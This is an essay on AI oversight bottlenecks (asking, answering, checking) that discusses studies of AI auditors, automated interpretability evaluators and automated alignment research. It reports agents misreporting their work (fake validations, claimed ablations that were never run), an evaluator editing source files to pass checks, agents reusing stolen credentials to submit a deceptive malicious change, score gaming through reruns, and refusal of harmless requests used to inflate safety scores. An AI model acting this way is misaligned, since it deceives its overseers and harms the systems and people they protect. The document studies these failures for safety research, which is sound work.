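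## Whether oversight is limited by asking, answering or checking

An auditor who reads a sample of transcripts may notice a fault that nobody had defined. Someone still has to investigate it, and the people responsible for the model have to be able to tell whether the investigation got it right. For any particular fault, the chance of finding it is therefore a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{asked}) \times P(\text{answered correctly} \mid \text{asked}) \times P(\text{recognised as correct} \mid \text{answered correctly})$$

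Suppose a model flatters users who mention their job, and auditors have a 0.3 chance of asking a question that could reveal the flattery, a 0.8 chance of then getting the right answer, and a 0.9 chance of believing it.

| Change | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 |
| Perfect checking | 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.240 |
| Perfect answering | 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.270 |
| Twice the chance of asking | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 |

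Raising a factor from $p$ to 1 multiplies the result by $1/p$, so the smallest factor leaves the most room for gain. Perfect answering would improve these auditors' chances by at most a quarter, while always asking the right question would more than triple them, so in this sense asking is their bottleneck. The formula doesn't include cost, though, and a company might be able to perfect its checks for much less money than it would need to double the range of questions it asks.

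### When one answer prompts the next question

The formula also treats the three factors as separate, although in a real investigation one answer often prompts the next question. Suppose that the same auditors first ask about a symptom, such as why the model praised one user's essay. They get the right answer and believe it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and when they do, their chance of going on to ask about jobs rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Their overall chance of asking about jobs is then

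$$0.72 \times 0.6 + 0.28 \times 0.3 = 0.516$$

and their chance of finding the fault is 0.516 × 0.72, or about 0.37. Perfect answering would raise this to 0.51. That is a gain of 38% instead of 25%, because better answers also lead to better questions.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second, they pointed out gaps in the data, so OpenAI invited them again and supplied a much larger set. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. One agent with that name had organised hundreds of others.

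Another weakness is that the last factor doesn't account for wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. A reviewer who believes every answer scores a perfect 1 because they recognise every correct one, but they also accept every false alarm. Anyone who uses the formula to compare auditing methods therefore also needs to know how often each method leads people to accept a wrong answer.

### The case that checking is the limit

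Some researchers think oversight is limited most by checking. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about work in progress, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, good software already exists, and researchers can test many claims by changing the model and observing the effect. Claude Code and Gemini could already look for circuits when told to. Tan argued that the bottleneck in 2025 had therefore shifted from running experiments to reviewing the results and knowing whether to trust them.

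The talk gave examples of results that nobody should have trusted. In one, an agent "validated" its circuit with code that only checked whether each component was on a list. In another, an agent claimed to have run ablations that did not appear in its code. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt either claim.

Tan's group later published *The Story is Not the Science*, whose evaluating agent, MechEvalAgent, runs the research code as well as reading the report. It applies three kinds of test:

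- *Coherence*: whether the code carries out the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- *Reproducibility*: whether the code runs, and whether a separate agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
- *Generalisability*: whether the finding holds for another model, new data or a related task.

The researchers applied these tests to 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by studying open-ended questions, and people had written the other ten. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The standard was strict, because MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times and a check counted as passed only if it passed every time. Some of the failures were also minor, such as a missing software package. Others undermined the conclusion:

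| Research | Problem | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, name completion | Said the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that scored −4.2% of the full model's performance | Both, though the human reviewer was less specific |
| Agent, acronyms | Scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples without saying so | MechEvalAgent |
| Agent, multilingual prompts | Presented a neuron's effect on one translation task as its effect on the whole task | Human reviewer |
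| People, erasing concepts from a model | Left out the code for two of the reported experiments | Both |

The name-completion agent may have been repeating a published conclusion that it remembered, a problem that also affects tests on known circuits.

Human reviewers found 87 problems across the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others, or 118 of the 138 problems found in total. It usually took under half an hour to review agents' work and about an hour to review people's work, while the human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project. Versions of MechEvalAgent that could not run the projects' code agreed with the human reviewers only about 45% of the time on average, compared with more than 80% for the full system.

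These figures probably overstate MechEvalAgent's performance somewhat. The human reviewers were three of the researchers who built it, each project had only one reviewer, and some of the extra problems were differences of interpretation, such as whether repeated code is redundant. The evaluator also had some of the faults it was built to catch. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy and run unchanged. Chenhao Tan had acknowledged in the talk that nobody yet knew how to evaluate such an evaluator.

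The results support the claim that checking is a serious limit on oversight, but they also show how much checking depends on asking. The human reviewers and MechEvalAgent worked from the same checklist, so both were likely to miss any kind of problem that wasn't on it. The researchers noticed that MechEvalAgent could find more problems without the checklist, but they kept the checklist so that they could compare the results. A project could pass every check and still explain something that didn't matter. The researchers leave it to people to judge a project's novelty and contribution.

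### A thousand pages of analysis

METR's investigators faced the checking problem on a much larger scale. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the agents' message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators couldn't read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable" and says it had to defer to them substantially.

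Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. An attacking agent had once used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent review the episode, the second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

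A second opinion from a copy of the same model can therefore repeat the first one's bias or make it worse. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR was partly relying on a model to report on its own conduct. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected any. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

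The errors came from both answering and checking. The analysis agents gave some wrong answers, and the investigators couldn't reliably tell which ones. Better checking would not have broadened the investigation, because METR and OpenAI had agreed in advance on seven questions. OpenAI had proposed one of them, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three topics that METR had recommended for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. An investigation can therefore fail to ask the right question because of an agreement or a deadline, as well as because nobody thought of it.

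METR's experience doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has a full set of correct answers about the incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured AI auditors on transcripts that METR's reviewers had already labelled. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

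Whether that is good enough depends on what the auditor needs to know. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The AI auditor catches 80 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only about 14% of its 575 flags are right, and somebody has to sort through them. But if the goal is to estimate how common sandbagging is, the known error rates can correct the total:

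$$\frac{0.0575 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

The result is the true rate of 1%. Hall and Thompson similarly find from their data that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but unsuitable where people must catch nearly every case. The correction also works only if somebody has named the fault and labelled enough examples to measure the auditor's errors.

### Do people choose better than agents?

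If asking questions is a bottleneck, it matters whether people are better at it than agents. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which Anthropic published in August 2026, might seem to show that they aren't. In the study, agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, complying with jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in data.

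For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score. The agents could read one another's results, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

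The score used three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. On each benchmark $b$, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from resisting 50% of jailbreaks to 80% has closed 60% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so closing 60% of the gap on one and 15% on another gives 30%. A method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

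Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better on almost every measure. Attempts to cheat were fairly rare. A monitor confirmed them for 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, none of which were among the methods the researchers reported. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

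A smaller experiment came closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 training methods, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and Anthropic reports a margin of 20% on deception.

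The contest favoured the agents. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. A researcher might have been able to fix that after seeing a first result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

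In a second experiment, agents could improve on the human ideas. Each of 30 new runs started from one of these ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully before they changed it, and could abandon it after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same behaviours, the agents chose where to start. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either. In a test on jailbreaks, these teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and all the teams ended up favouring one type of method. A language model also rated the best human ideas on sycophancy and power seeking as slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods.

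This is fairly good evidence that agents with a clear target don't need an experienced researcher to suggest a first method. But as Chen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read a survey of methods that people had published.

### What people had already chosen

In all these runs, "research direction" meant a way of training the model. People had already chosen the ten behaviours to fix, given each a specific definition, and picked a model that showed it and had room to improve. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. The agents' instructions named the benchmarks and included a hint about how to raise the score on each. In the three-factor formula, people had set the chance of asking to 1 for these ten behaviours, and the study measured how well agents could answer.

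The study shows how much those choices mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three more teams, each scored on a different jailbreak benchmark, had similar results. The agents succeeded at the tasks they were set, but the benchmarks were poor measures of what people cared about.

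Before a week-long run on a larger model, the researchers guessed that agents might make the model look safer by having it refuse harmless requests, so they added a check for this. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the check, and the best method that passed reached 21.6. If nobody had thought to ask about harmless requests, the method that scored 48.0 would have won, even though it made the model less useful.

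The capability checks in the main experiments were less sensitive. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every method still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops below roughly 11 to 13 points, so the agents had no reason to avoid losses that the check allowed.

Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They also list unknown failures as a weakness of the approach, since without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. The study doesn't test whether people or agents are better at thinking of an eleventh behaviour. AuditBench comes closer, since its agents had to come up with the hypothesis themselves and struggled most with that step, but it has no human investigators to compare them with.

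### Choosing questions is hard to check

Such a comparison is difficult partly because nobody has a reliable way to score a choice of question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from *fuzzy* ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The worrying tasks are those that people misjudge in systematic ways. The paper counts steering a body of research among these, because it requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

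Asking and checking are therefore harder to separate than the formula implies. If an agent proposes 50 questions about a new model, somebody has to judge whether they are the right 50, and that may be harder than answering any of them. Scientists have often misjudged which questions to ask. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they studied it for decades. Experiments eventually showed that they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on being corrected in this way, because the experiment that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

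They expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

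Several studies can also share a mistake. Suppose that ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. A reviewer could check each study carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident about the model. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, as METR's two analysis agents may have done.

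The argument is mostly theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often such errors occur. It also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's results, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason for choosing tasks that a benchmark can score. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, since one shows what agents can do once people have made success measurable, and the other is about work where people can't make it measurable.

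*Alignment is not solved* argues optimistically that researchers can already measure progress in many areas, for instance by using automated audits to score how well a company has aligned its models. In other areas, people could probably write a rubric, let agents optimise for it, and revise it until it became hard to exploit. The week-long run suggests that this can work, because a check on refusals kept the agents from winning with an obvious trick. But each revision depends on somebody noticing what the current rubric misses, so the method replaces one hard question with a series of smaller ones that still have to be asked. If agents also write the rubrics, as Bowkis and colleagues expect at a later stage of automation, a flaw in one rubric could affect every study that relies on it.

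Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help measure skill at choosing questions. Researchers would take a completed project that is too recent to be in a model's training data, give an agent the notes, code and meeting records up to a point partway through, and have it continue. They could then compare its decisions with those of the original researchers. The original researchers' next step wouldn't always be the right answer, since they may have missed something too. The most useful projects would be ones where people tried several approaches and later found out which had been worthwhile.
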